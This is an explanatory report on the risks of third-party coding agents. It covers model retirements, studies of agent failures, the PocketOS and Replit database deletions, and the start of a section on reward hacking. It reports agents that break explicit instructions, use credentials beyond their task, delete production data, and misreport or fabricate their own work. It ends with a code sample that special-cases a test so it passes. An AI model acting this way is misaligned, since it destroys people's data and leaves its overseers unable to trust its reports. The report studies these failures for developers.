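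Suppliers handle requests differently after a model's retirement date. Requests for the retired OpenAI models will fail because OpenAI does not reroute them, according to TecAdmin (2026), a site for system administrators. Google has also shut down many models outright, but it reroutes requests for a few others to a newer model. Google's release notes describe this for two models in October, and a retirement calendar from TecAdmin (2026) lists two more for December.

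| Model requested | From | What the request gets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 or o3 | 11 December 2026 | An error |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 December 2026 | An answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 December 2026 | An answer from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | An answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 October 2026 | An answer from Gemini 3.6 Flash |

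When requests to a withdrawn model return an error, somebody notices. Rerouting them to another model keeps the tool running. That is convenient for a chatbot but riskier for an agent that can run commands, because nobody may have tested the new model with that agent's harness. Rerouting can also change the price. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro are now charged at the Gemini 3.8 Flash price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

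Google's notice was also confusing. On 18 September Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". Eight weeks later both models were on TecAdmin's calendar. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted even less time. Google released it on 13 August and began rerouting its requests on 8 October. The rules also differ between Google's services. On its cloud platform for businesses, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google Cloud.

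A supplier can change its recommended replacement during the notice period. In June, OpenAI recommended that GPT-5 users move to GPT-5.5, according to a table quoted in the developer forum thread *Clarification needed*. By mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 Sol. A team that tested GPT-5.5 in June can still use it, because OpenAI has set no shutdown date for it, but the team may have to test and switch to another model sooner than it expected.

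Replacing a model can take more than changing its name in a settings file. GPT-5 had a "minimal" setting for how much it reasons before answering, which two of the replacements lack. One of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, can make tool calls only through OpenAI's newer interface, so an agent built on the older one needs new code. Terra is the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini and costs $1 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output, up from $0.25 and $2. Agents use far more input than output. A job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $1.50 instead of $0.45, before any discount for repeated text.

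The maker of a third-party tool does most of this work and also decides when to drop a model. GitHub planned to remove Gemini 2.5 Pro from Copilot on 31 July 2026, four months before Google's rerouting began, according to AInauten News' *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026). A developer who follows only the model supplier's schedule can therefore lose access to a model sooner than expected.

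Suppliers sometimes change an agent's tools as well as its model. In September, Google replaced a ready-made coding agent that other companies can build on. The old version wrote files with a tool called `write_file`, which rewrote the whole file. The new version creates files with `write_to_file` and edits them with a separate tool that replaces a range of lines. Google shut the old version down 18 days later. Software that ran these tools itself had to change, and so would any safety check that looked for the old name. For example, the new agent would never have triggered a rule that required approval before every `write_file` call.

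### When the model gets worse without notice

A supplier can also accidentally make a model perform worse while its name and version stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made some of its answers worse between August and early September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context. It initially affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes excluded the most likely next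 word from the model's options.

Anthropic fixed the first fault on 4 September, a month after it began. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could examine. The three faults also overlapped, so users reported a confusing mix of symptoms, though many users had no trouble.

Claude Code is Anthropic's own tool, but the faults were in the service behind it, so they could also affect third-party tools. The severity probably depended on which service hosted the model. On Amazon's service, the first fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two tools offering the same model in the same week could therefore have given their users different results.

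Developers often suspect that suppliers quietly weaken a model when they run short of computing power. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand. Shortages do affect users in more visible ways. The Pragmatic Engineer describes Anthropic's usage limits in 2026 and a new subscriber who lost access to Claude Code within days of paying for it.

### Safety filters and government orders

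A supplier can keep a model available and still refuse some kinds of work. Security work is difficult to judge because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers most defensive work, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI approves particular customers, and a developer who uses its models through a tool maker's account may not count as approved. Using the developer's own key might help, if the approval is attached to the developer's account and the tool passes the request on unchanged. OpenAI will also retire a preview of its security model GPT-5.5 Cyber on 1 February 2027. It describes the replacement only as the most capable such model "available to you", so two companies with the same tool may end up with different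 models.

A government can force a supplier to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both events. Losing its best model for 19 days is a serious interruption for a tool maker, and no contract with the supplier would have prevented it.

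### What helps

Using more than one supplier is the most effective precaution against a dispute like OpenAI's with Cursor, because the tool keeps working, with fewer models to choose from. It works less well if the alternative is untested, because a rules file or editing tool that suits one model may not suit another. Separate suppliers can also run into trouble at the same time, as the government's actions in June showed.

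*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that teams should keep their prompts, project rules and tests in a form that does not depend on one supplier or platform. A later example of the risk is OpenAI's plan to shut down both its service for storing customers' reusable prompts and its Evals dashboard, which customers used for testing models, on 30 November 2026. Teams that kept their tests there had to move them by that date, less than two weeks before GPT-5 was due to be withdrawn.

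Pinning a version means requesting a particular dated release, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, instead of a general name that the supplier can point at something newer. Google's `gemini-flash-latest`, for example, changed models in January 2026 and again in May. Pinning prevents that kind of change, but it does not delay retirement. The dated release of GPT-5 retires on the same day as the general name. Pinning also does not protect against faults like Anthropic's, which occurred in the servers rather than the model. Even a request for an exact model can be rerouted, as Google did with requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Whoever runs the harness should therefore log both the model requested and, where the supplier reports it, the model that answered.

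Regression tests, which repeat the same tasks after every change, are the best way to find out whether a replacement is good enough. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. The team has to make this comparison while the old model still works. OpenAI's list of models includes a `shutdown_date` field, so a program can warn the team early. For an agent, the tests should also cover behaviour that has little to do with solving the task, such as whether the agent stops when the developer refuses permission. A small team will probably still miss a mild decline, because detecting one takes hundreds of tasks.

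Open-weight models offer the most protection against a supplier's decisions, because the developer cannot retire, reroute or secretly change a copy that a company has downloaded. But the company then has to do more of the safety work itself, as with Kimi in Copilot, and an unchanged copy keeps its weaknesses. If the company pays a host to run the model, the host could also make changes.

Some developers use these models without realizing it, because tool makers adapt and sell them under their own brands. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Tech Brew's *Deal or no deal* (2026). This gave Cursor a model that no American supplier could take away, which probably strengthened its position when OpenAI threatened to leave. But customers who chose "Composer" in the menu could not tell from the name that a Chinese company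 had done much of the training.

In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees objected to American companies' dependence on Chinese open models. They found that companies including Cursor's maker were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

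Running a Chinese model on American servers can keep customers' code out of China, but the model may still have flaws or hidden behaviour from training. Customers therefore have good reason to ask which model a tool maker started from. The recommended ban would also bring back the risk of losing the use of a model, which open weights were supposed to remove. A company with federal contracts could keep its copy of the model and still have to stop using it, so it needs a tested replacement as much as a company that rents a model from OpenAI.

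## What goes wrong in ordinary use?

Coding agents often fail even when nobody has attacked them or changed the model. Usually the developer loses some time and patience correcting an agent that ignored an instruction or reported a fix that does not work. A small number of failures destroy work or data. In many failures of both kinds, the agent already had the information it needed but did not use it.

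### The failures people report

Users report problems with a GitHub project by opening a public "issue". In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues about 13 code models and agents to find harm that an agent caused during normal use, with no attacker. Votes by three language models narrowed these to 789 issues, and human reviewers confirmed 547. Many issues describe several failures, so the counts below overlap.

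| What the agent did | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | Changed existing files after the developer forbade it |
| Deleted or overwrote something important | 134 | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
| Bypassed an authorization or access limit | 100 | Left its permitted folder and edited another project |
| Lost track of the project or of earlier instructions | 89 | Relied on eight-day-old notes and nearly replaced a working system |
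| Claimed an action it had not taken | 86 | Reported undoing a change that was still there |
| Fabricated evidence | 53 | Invented a history of code changes to explain a crash |
| Gave false assurance | 50 | Called code ready for production when it had 16 serious security holes |

Two of these examples come from the same issue. A developer asked Claude Code to patch a live service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. It then claimed to have reversed the change. The agent also added a library without checking that it worked on the service's platform, which crashed production and forced an emergency rollback.

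An agent can also do harm without breaking any instruction. Another developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose a business-grade database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and needlessly duplicated other services, without warning the developer about the cost. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The set-up should have cost about $30.

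The reviewers rated 176 of the 547 incidents "high", meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 "critical", meaning immediate and irreversible harm. Together these make up 60% of the incidents. The scale is fairly loose, since the cloud bill counts as critical. Users reported lost data in 170 incidents and a security breach in 101.

More than 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, which both require it to change things. About two-thirds of the incidents in each of these tasks were high or critical in severity, while more than half of those in documentation and optimization were less severe. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the danger grows with the agent's freedom to make changes. That is plausible, but developers may also ask for bug fixes more often.

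Complaints can show what kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are. Calculating a failure rate requires counting the tasks that went well, and users don't open issues about those. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than an ignored formatting rule. The 60% figure therefore describes the complaints and is weak evidence about the typical failure.

The sample also represents third-party tools poorly. Claude Code dominates it, and every incident the paper cites individually comes from Claude Code's page. Copilot and Cursor are not among the 13 projects. Al Hasan and Biswas also left out six agent frameworks, including OpenHands and Aider, because most of their issues concerned the software around the model. That choice probably removed many failures caused by a poor fit between a harness and another company's model. They checked 15 incidents and attributed nine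 to the model and six to the harness, but that is too few to establish a general split.

### What happens in everyday sessions

Logs of ordinary sessions give a better idea of the typical failure. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from developers who published their logs between September 2024 and April 2026. They counted an "episode" whenever a developer's later messages showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. GPT-5.4 picked out candidate episodes, then discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

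An episode can take more than one form, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
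| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a faulty command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Many of these episodes are mundane. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration. Another asked whether a page could be paginated. The agent instead made it load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page.

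The table gives shares of episodes, not rates. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per developer message and command-line sessions had 0.051. Multiplying by the shares gives roughly four broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and two or three on the command line. This does not show that command-line agents follow constraints better, because one command-line message often starts much more work, and the two groups used different agents for different tasks.

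In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and reduced trust for the developer. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent helping to set up passwordless login changed a user database in a way that destroyed existing users' data, and its next changes would have deleted the database again.

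The 90.5% figure is less exact than it looks. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' severity labels in only 64% of test cases, and the experts agreed with each other in only 71%. Tang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to repeat the analysis on 500 sessions. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an episode was a nuisance or did easily reversed damage. Both put hard-to-reverse damage below 2%, so the finding that it is rare seems reliable.

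Only 9.3% of episodes have a visible resolution in the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer complained, and in 3% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on developers keeping watch. They may be right, but their method inflates the 91.5% figure, because episodes are identified by complaints and developers usually don't complain when an agent corrects itself first.

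The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall may be due to the growing number of command-line sessions, which had a lower rate. Broken constraints and misreported work came to make up a larger share of the episodes, and faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach a smaller share.

A type of failure can become less common even as its share of episodes grows, if episodes themselves become less common. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share with a broken constraint rose from 30% to 45%, broken constraints would fall from 3 to 2.7 per 100 messages. The share with a broken constraint grew in both editors and command-line tools. For misreported work, the growth is not statistically significant in either group alone.

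### Are these failures severe or mild?

Sixty per cent of the GitHub incidents were high or critical in severity, while fewer than one in a thousand session episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. These findings are compatible because people open issues about the worst things that happen to them, while the session logs also include every small correction. The severity scales also differ, so a crash that took hours to repair could count as "high" on one and "easily reversed" on the other.

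Some serious harm is probably missing from the logs. The $2,400 cloud bill would not appear in them because it arrived months after the session. A developer whose agent has deleted customer data may not publish the log. The logs also include few private company projects, where an agent is more likely to have access to something valuable.

Rare failures add up when developers run many sessions. Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900, so at that rate a company whose developers ran 1,000 sessions a day would have one roughly every two days. With only 11 cases, the true rate could easily be half or nearly double the observed rate, and it would depend heavily on what the agents could access.

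Agents with more independence are probably riskier. When command-line agents did damage, 31% of it affected the wider project, for example by putting the wrong page on a live site, and 8% affected outside systems. For agents in editors, the figures were 13% and 2%. Nearly all the sessions behind the mild figures had a developer who was replying to the agent and could stop a mistake before it spread, so those figures are weak evidence about agents that work unattended for hours.

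### How a run goes wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when failures begin. They examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, with seven models in three harnesses and no developer present. None of the harnesses came from the companies that trained the models, so in this respect the set-up resembles a third-party tool. The models, which date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, failed in 1,184 runs (66%). Current models would probably fail much less often, though perhaps in similar ways.

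A Claude model drafted an account of each failed run, and two people checked it independently. They marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7 and the point after which the agent never recovered by about step 12. The first visible sign, if there was one, typically came around step 16.

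In a typical run, the agent had one step between the decisive error and the point of no return, although in 239 runs it had more than ten. The reviewers identified that point in hindsight, based on the agent's failure to recover, so a developer who stepped in might still have rescued the run.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, and the agent continued as if it had worked, building the entire site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when its command to save the work to the project's history failed because there was no project there.

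A wrong belief of this kind, which the agent never checked, was the most common cause of a decisive error, at 31%. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused another 15%. These two causes, together with misread output, ignored warnings and hasty action, made up 58% of decisive errors. All of these errors were misuses of available information, meaning that the agent could have avoided them with information it had or could easily have checked. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the computing environment for most of the rest. Misuse of available information was the largest category for every combination of model and harness, ranging from 44% to 80%.

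In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on at least one of these signs in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Some of that gap may be because the successful runs involved easier tasks, where an error message points more clearly to its cause.

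Few agents stopped once a run could no longer succeed. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mainly kept trying to fix the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 26%, it fabricated evidence of success at some point, usually after success was no longer possible.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could catch these failures in time. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the early part of each of 600 runs and asked whether the run was already lost. Its warnings were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the lost runs, or 29% when it also had the task's requirements. It rarely gave a warning while the run could still be saved.

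### Why agents overstep

A wrong belief about the project explains why an agent builds a site in the wrong folder, but not why an agent changes a file that the developer told it to leave alone. Researchers have proposed several reasons for the second failure, some with much better evidence than others.

Vague requests are one of the best-supported causes of overreach. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless jobs in two otherwise identical versions, one with and one without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. In one test, a developer asked it to tidy a folder, and it deleted the only copy of the production credentials along with the rubbish. Removing the statement raised the rate of overreach by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model tested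 in more than one harness.

This is strong evidence that agents are more likely to overreach when limits are left unstated. It does not show how often they overstep in normal work, because Qu and colleagues chose tasks with something tempting to delete or read and switched off the permission checks. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in 19.5% of harmless tasks, but this does not show the rate in normal work either, because its scenarios were designed to provoke such actions.

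The harness also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one harness and 27.7% in another. The lowest rates were in OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. This variation fits the earlier finding by Do and colleagues that the same model makes very different unrequested changes in different harnesses.

Asking questions might help agents, but mostly when the goal is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that receiving the information they asked for would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear or missing, 8 when background information was, and only 3 when a constraint was. Perhaps agents seldom ask about constraints they have no reason to suspect. A developer who wants a file left alone should say so, even if it seems obvious.

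But a stated limit can disappear when the harness summarizes a long session, because the summary may keep the goal and drop the restrictions. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that was repairing a production system and had to wait for a manager's approval before restoring an earlier version. Agents broke such rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when it kept them. Putting the missing rule back prevented the violation in the same task. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports the same effect in seven model families, with agents carrying out actions they had refused before the summary.

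An agent can also stop following a restriction that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares instructions to do something with instructions not to. By the thirteenth turn of one debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every answer, but broke a ban on bullet points in 63% of them. A developer who sees that the agent still does what it was told to do could wrongly conclude that it follows the prohibitions too.

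These experiments show that forgetting can cause violations, but not how many it causes in practice. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of episodes to lost context, but most of their sessions were short, which left little time for forgetting. They also put 36.5% of episodes in a broad category for failing to follow a clear instruction, and some of those may involve forgotten instructions too. On GitHub, monthly reports of forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026, perhaps because newer models could take in more text.

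There is less evidence that agents' habits override developers' instructions. Tang and colleagues found this in 2.4% of episodes. Some agents, for example, added checks for unusual cases to scripts that developers had asked them to keep minimal, and others refused to use a newer AI model because they did not know it existed. The true share could be higher because the logs do not reliably show the tool maker's hidden instructions, so a habit that came from the harness could look like disobedience by the model. Nobody has yet separated the two in real sessions.

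The last explanation is that training rewards agents for completing tasks and passing tests more than for obeying instructions or reporting honestly. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed 122 of the incidents they studied to agents taking shortcuts to finish a task, such as silencing errors by disabling the code that produced them. The fabricated successes in lost runs fit this explanation. So does the growing share of broken constraints as faulty code becomes less common, because tests can check whether code works much more easily than whether an agent respected the developer's wishes.

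None of these studies varied how a model was trained, so they cannot show that training caused the behaviour. Some of the GitHub reports quote agents confessing to taking shortcuts, but this is weak evidence, because an agent that has just received an angry complaint may produce a plausible confession whether or not it is true. The shortcuts are well documented, though, and a developer can look for them by checking whether the agent has disabled code or weakened a test.

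## How did a coding agent delete a company's production database?

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software to car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) also date it to 24 April. An early report in the AI Incident Database gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

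The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single delete request. The volume held the production data, and the deletion, which Crane says took nine seconds, also removed the backups.

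Railway confirms the last part of these events, including the request and the token. The earlier part comes from Crane, whose account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation, as Futurism points out. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* says Crane later showed the rules file, the file with the token and the session log on camera. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the model was not to blame.

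### Why the agent did not stop

In its rules file, PocketOS had told the agent never to guess and never to run destructive commands that the user had not requested, ServiceNow reports. The model had both rules in its context but produced the command anyway. It apparently treated the volume as belonging only to staging. Crane does not explain how the agent came to send the ID of a production volume.

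The harness could still have blocked the command or asked for approval. Crane does not say whether Cursor's permission prompts were on or the agent was free to run commands without asking, so it is hard to judge Cursor's part. If the prompts were on, either Cursor failed to show one or somebody approved the command. The agent sent its request with `curl`, an ordinary program for contacting web services, so a filter that looked only for familiar deletion commands would have missed it.

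According to Crane, Cursor's documentation promises guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy production systems. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A restriction built into the software that runs the agent is usually stronger than a written instruction to the model, but it can also have bugs.

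### Why the token could do so much

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it could also delete any volume in the account. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this and that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do everything.

Railway disputes part of that. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest option. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

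Both accounts can be mostly true. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists all allow the same actions and differ only in where they work. Crane needed a token that could only change web addresses. Only Railway's login system for outside apps, as Abdelwahab describes it, offered permissions that specific.

### Why nobody had to confirm

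A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same deletion through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts rely on the API to carry out any valid request. This is a good reason not to require a typed confirmation, since nobody may be present to type it when a script runs, but it does not explain the lack of a delay.

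Railway knew that this API call could destroy a customer's data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban describes using the same call to delete the wrong production volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website.

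Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. Railway instead gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. By August the delay was working, but it confused a customer, meirelon. The volumes stayed visible during the delay, so meirelon repeated the deletions and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that they were failing.

### What happened to the backups

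By February 2026, Railway already warned in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Even earlier, a customer, tlonny, had asked about this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried about accidentally wiping production and its backups while clearing test volumes. PocketOS's most recent other backup was three months old.

According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups "look unavailable" on Railway's website. He says Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, but he does not say which copy it used for PocketOS. The employee who answered antjanlaban had not mentioned these backups. Perhaps none was usable in that case, or perhaps Railway made more effort for Crane because his post drew millions of views. Either way, customers could not count on Railway to recover their data.

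The new delay does not prevent all data loss. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) described in *Production Data Loss* how they lost a database by replacing its volume. A reply explained that the delay protects a volume from being deleted, but not from being wiped. In August, Railway was still advising customers to export separate copies of their data, because its volume backups do not protect against deletion of the volume.

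### When the data came back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover any of the data. PocketOS had restored its three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

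Railway recovered the data on Sunday 26 April, according to Leib's ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates Crane's announcement 27 April, probably because of time zones. It describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway says that PocketOS got all its data back. Crane's post about three months of lost bookings dates from the day before the recovery.

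Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that it was done within an hour. Both times are measured from when Cooper stepped in, about two days after the deletion, although Crane had contacted him publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but acknowledged that the API had lacked the delay. Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. He told Leib he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

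### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though many headlines called it a confession.

The harness sent the model the text of the session, ending with Crane's question, and the model answered by producing a likely continuation. By then the text included the rules, the command and the news that production data was gone. A different model that had no part in the deletion could have written much the same explanation from the same text. The confessions quoted in the GitHub reports have the same weakness.

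Some of the answer can be checked against the session log, which should show whether the agent looked up the volume or read Railway's documentation before the deletion. The claim that the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging is harder to test. If the agent wrote that down before it sent the request, the log supports the claim. Otherwise, the only evidence is the later explanation.

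The agent also said it had broken one of Cursor's own rules, which it quoted as "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" without a request. Git is a program that records changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent broke at most the spirit of that rule. It did break PocketOS's broader rule. The existing rules were clear enough, but someone who accepted the whole confession might conclude that the agent needed stricter ones.

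### Which limit would have broken the chain?

| Limit | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Would it have saved the data? |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | No, PocketOS had one | No |
| Approval of every command | Only if the person noticed `volumeDelete` and refused | Only if it stopped the deletion |
| No Railway token within the agent's reach | Yes | Yes |
| A token limited to staging | Yes, unless staging shared the volume | Yes, on the same condition |
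| A 48-hour delay | No | Yes, if someone noticed in time |
| A recent backup outside Railway | No | Mostly |

Keeping the token away from the agent, or limiting what the token could do, would have been the best prevention, because it doesn't depend on the model being right about a volume. The delay is the best fallback. PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored the data without waiting for Cooper. The delay would also have helped antjanlaban, who had a legitimate reason to delete a volume but picked the wrong one.

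### Replit and later cases

Replit's coding agent also ran on other companies' models. In July 2025 it deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out Replit and posting about it on X. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission.

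The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and it worked. An agent can be wrong about its own actions even when the error takes only minutes to check, which is another reason to doubt what it writes about its motives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat.

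A third database was lost in July 2026, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands to repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma uses a "shadow" database as scratch space for this comparison, and the agent gave it the address of the production database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, and the developer recovered only part of the data from backups.

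This command sounds harmless, so a developer might well have approved it. Prisma says that the tool empties the shadow database on every run without asking, and that its documentation could only warn against using the real database as the shadow. The company has since redesigned the tool to prevent such mistakes, and is promoting the new version. Unlike Cursor's agent, this one stopped and reported the damage before anyone asked, so the developer could check at once that the tables were empty.

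Another deletion followed an automatic change of model. In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had Claude Fable write a script to clear up temporary files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested the script's safeguard against deleting Guillemot's home directory, and the safeguard worked. But the test's clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data. Tom's Hardware suspects that Fable would have caught the error, but Fable never ran the test.

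In all four cases, the agent could access valuable data that it did not need to change, and a command affected something outside the task. Nothing outside the model stopped the command in time. How much data the owner recovered depended on copies that the agent had not destroyed.

### What the publicised cases cannot show

Like the complaints on GitHub, these cases show that agents can delete production data but not how often they do. The session logs that Tang and colleagues analysed are better evidence of how frequently this happens.

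How much publicity an incident gets also depends on more than the damage. A strange apology from an AI makes a good headline, and a company may prefer to keep a loss of customer data quiet. Some accounts are also hard to verify. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 working files in September 2026 after following folder links out of a test copy, but the story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

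The headlines also can't show whether agents are more dangerous than people, because similar incidents can get very different amounts of attention. Crane's post about an agent's nine-second deletion drew more than 6.8 million views, while antjanlaban's thread reporting the same mistake with the same API call got one reply.

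## Can developers tell whether an agent's work is right?

Some agent mistakes, such as deleting a database, are obvious, but wrong code that passes its tests can go unnoticed for months. Agents sometimes produce such code by gaming the tests. Developers catch many of an agent's mistakes by reading its work and trying it out. These checks give much stronger evidence that the work is right than passing tests or the agent's own report.

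### Work that only looks finished

An agent told to make the tests pass can do so without fixing anything. It can edit the test, write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, or silence the error that made the test fail. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score in a way the person who set the task did not want.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, give a simple example. A developer wants a function that checks whether a number is prime, but one of the tests wrongly says that 7 is not prime. An agent could write this:

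```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1))
```

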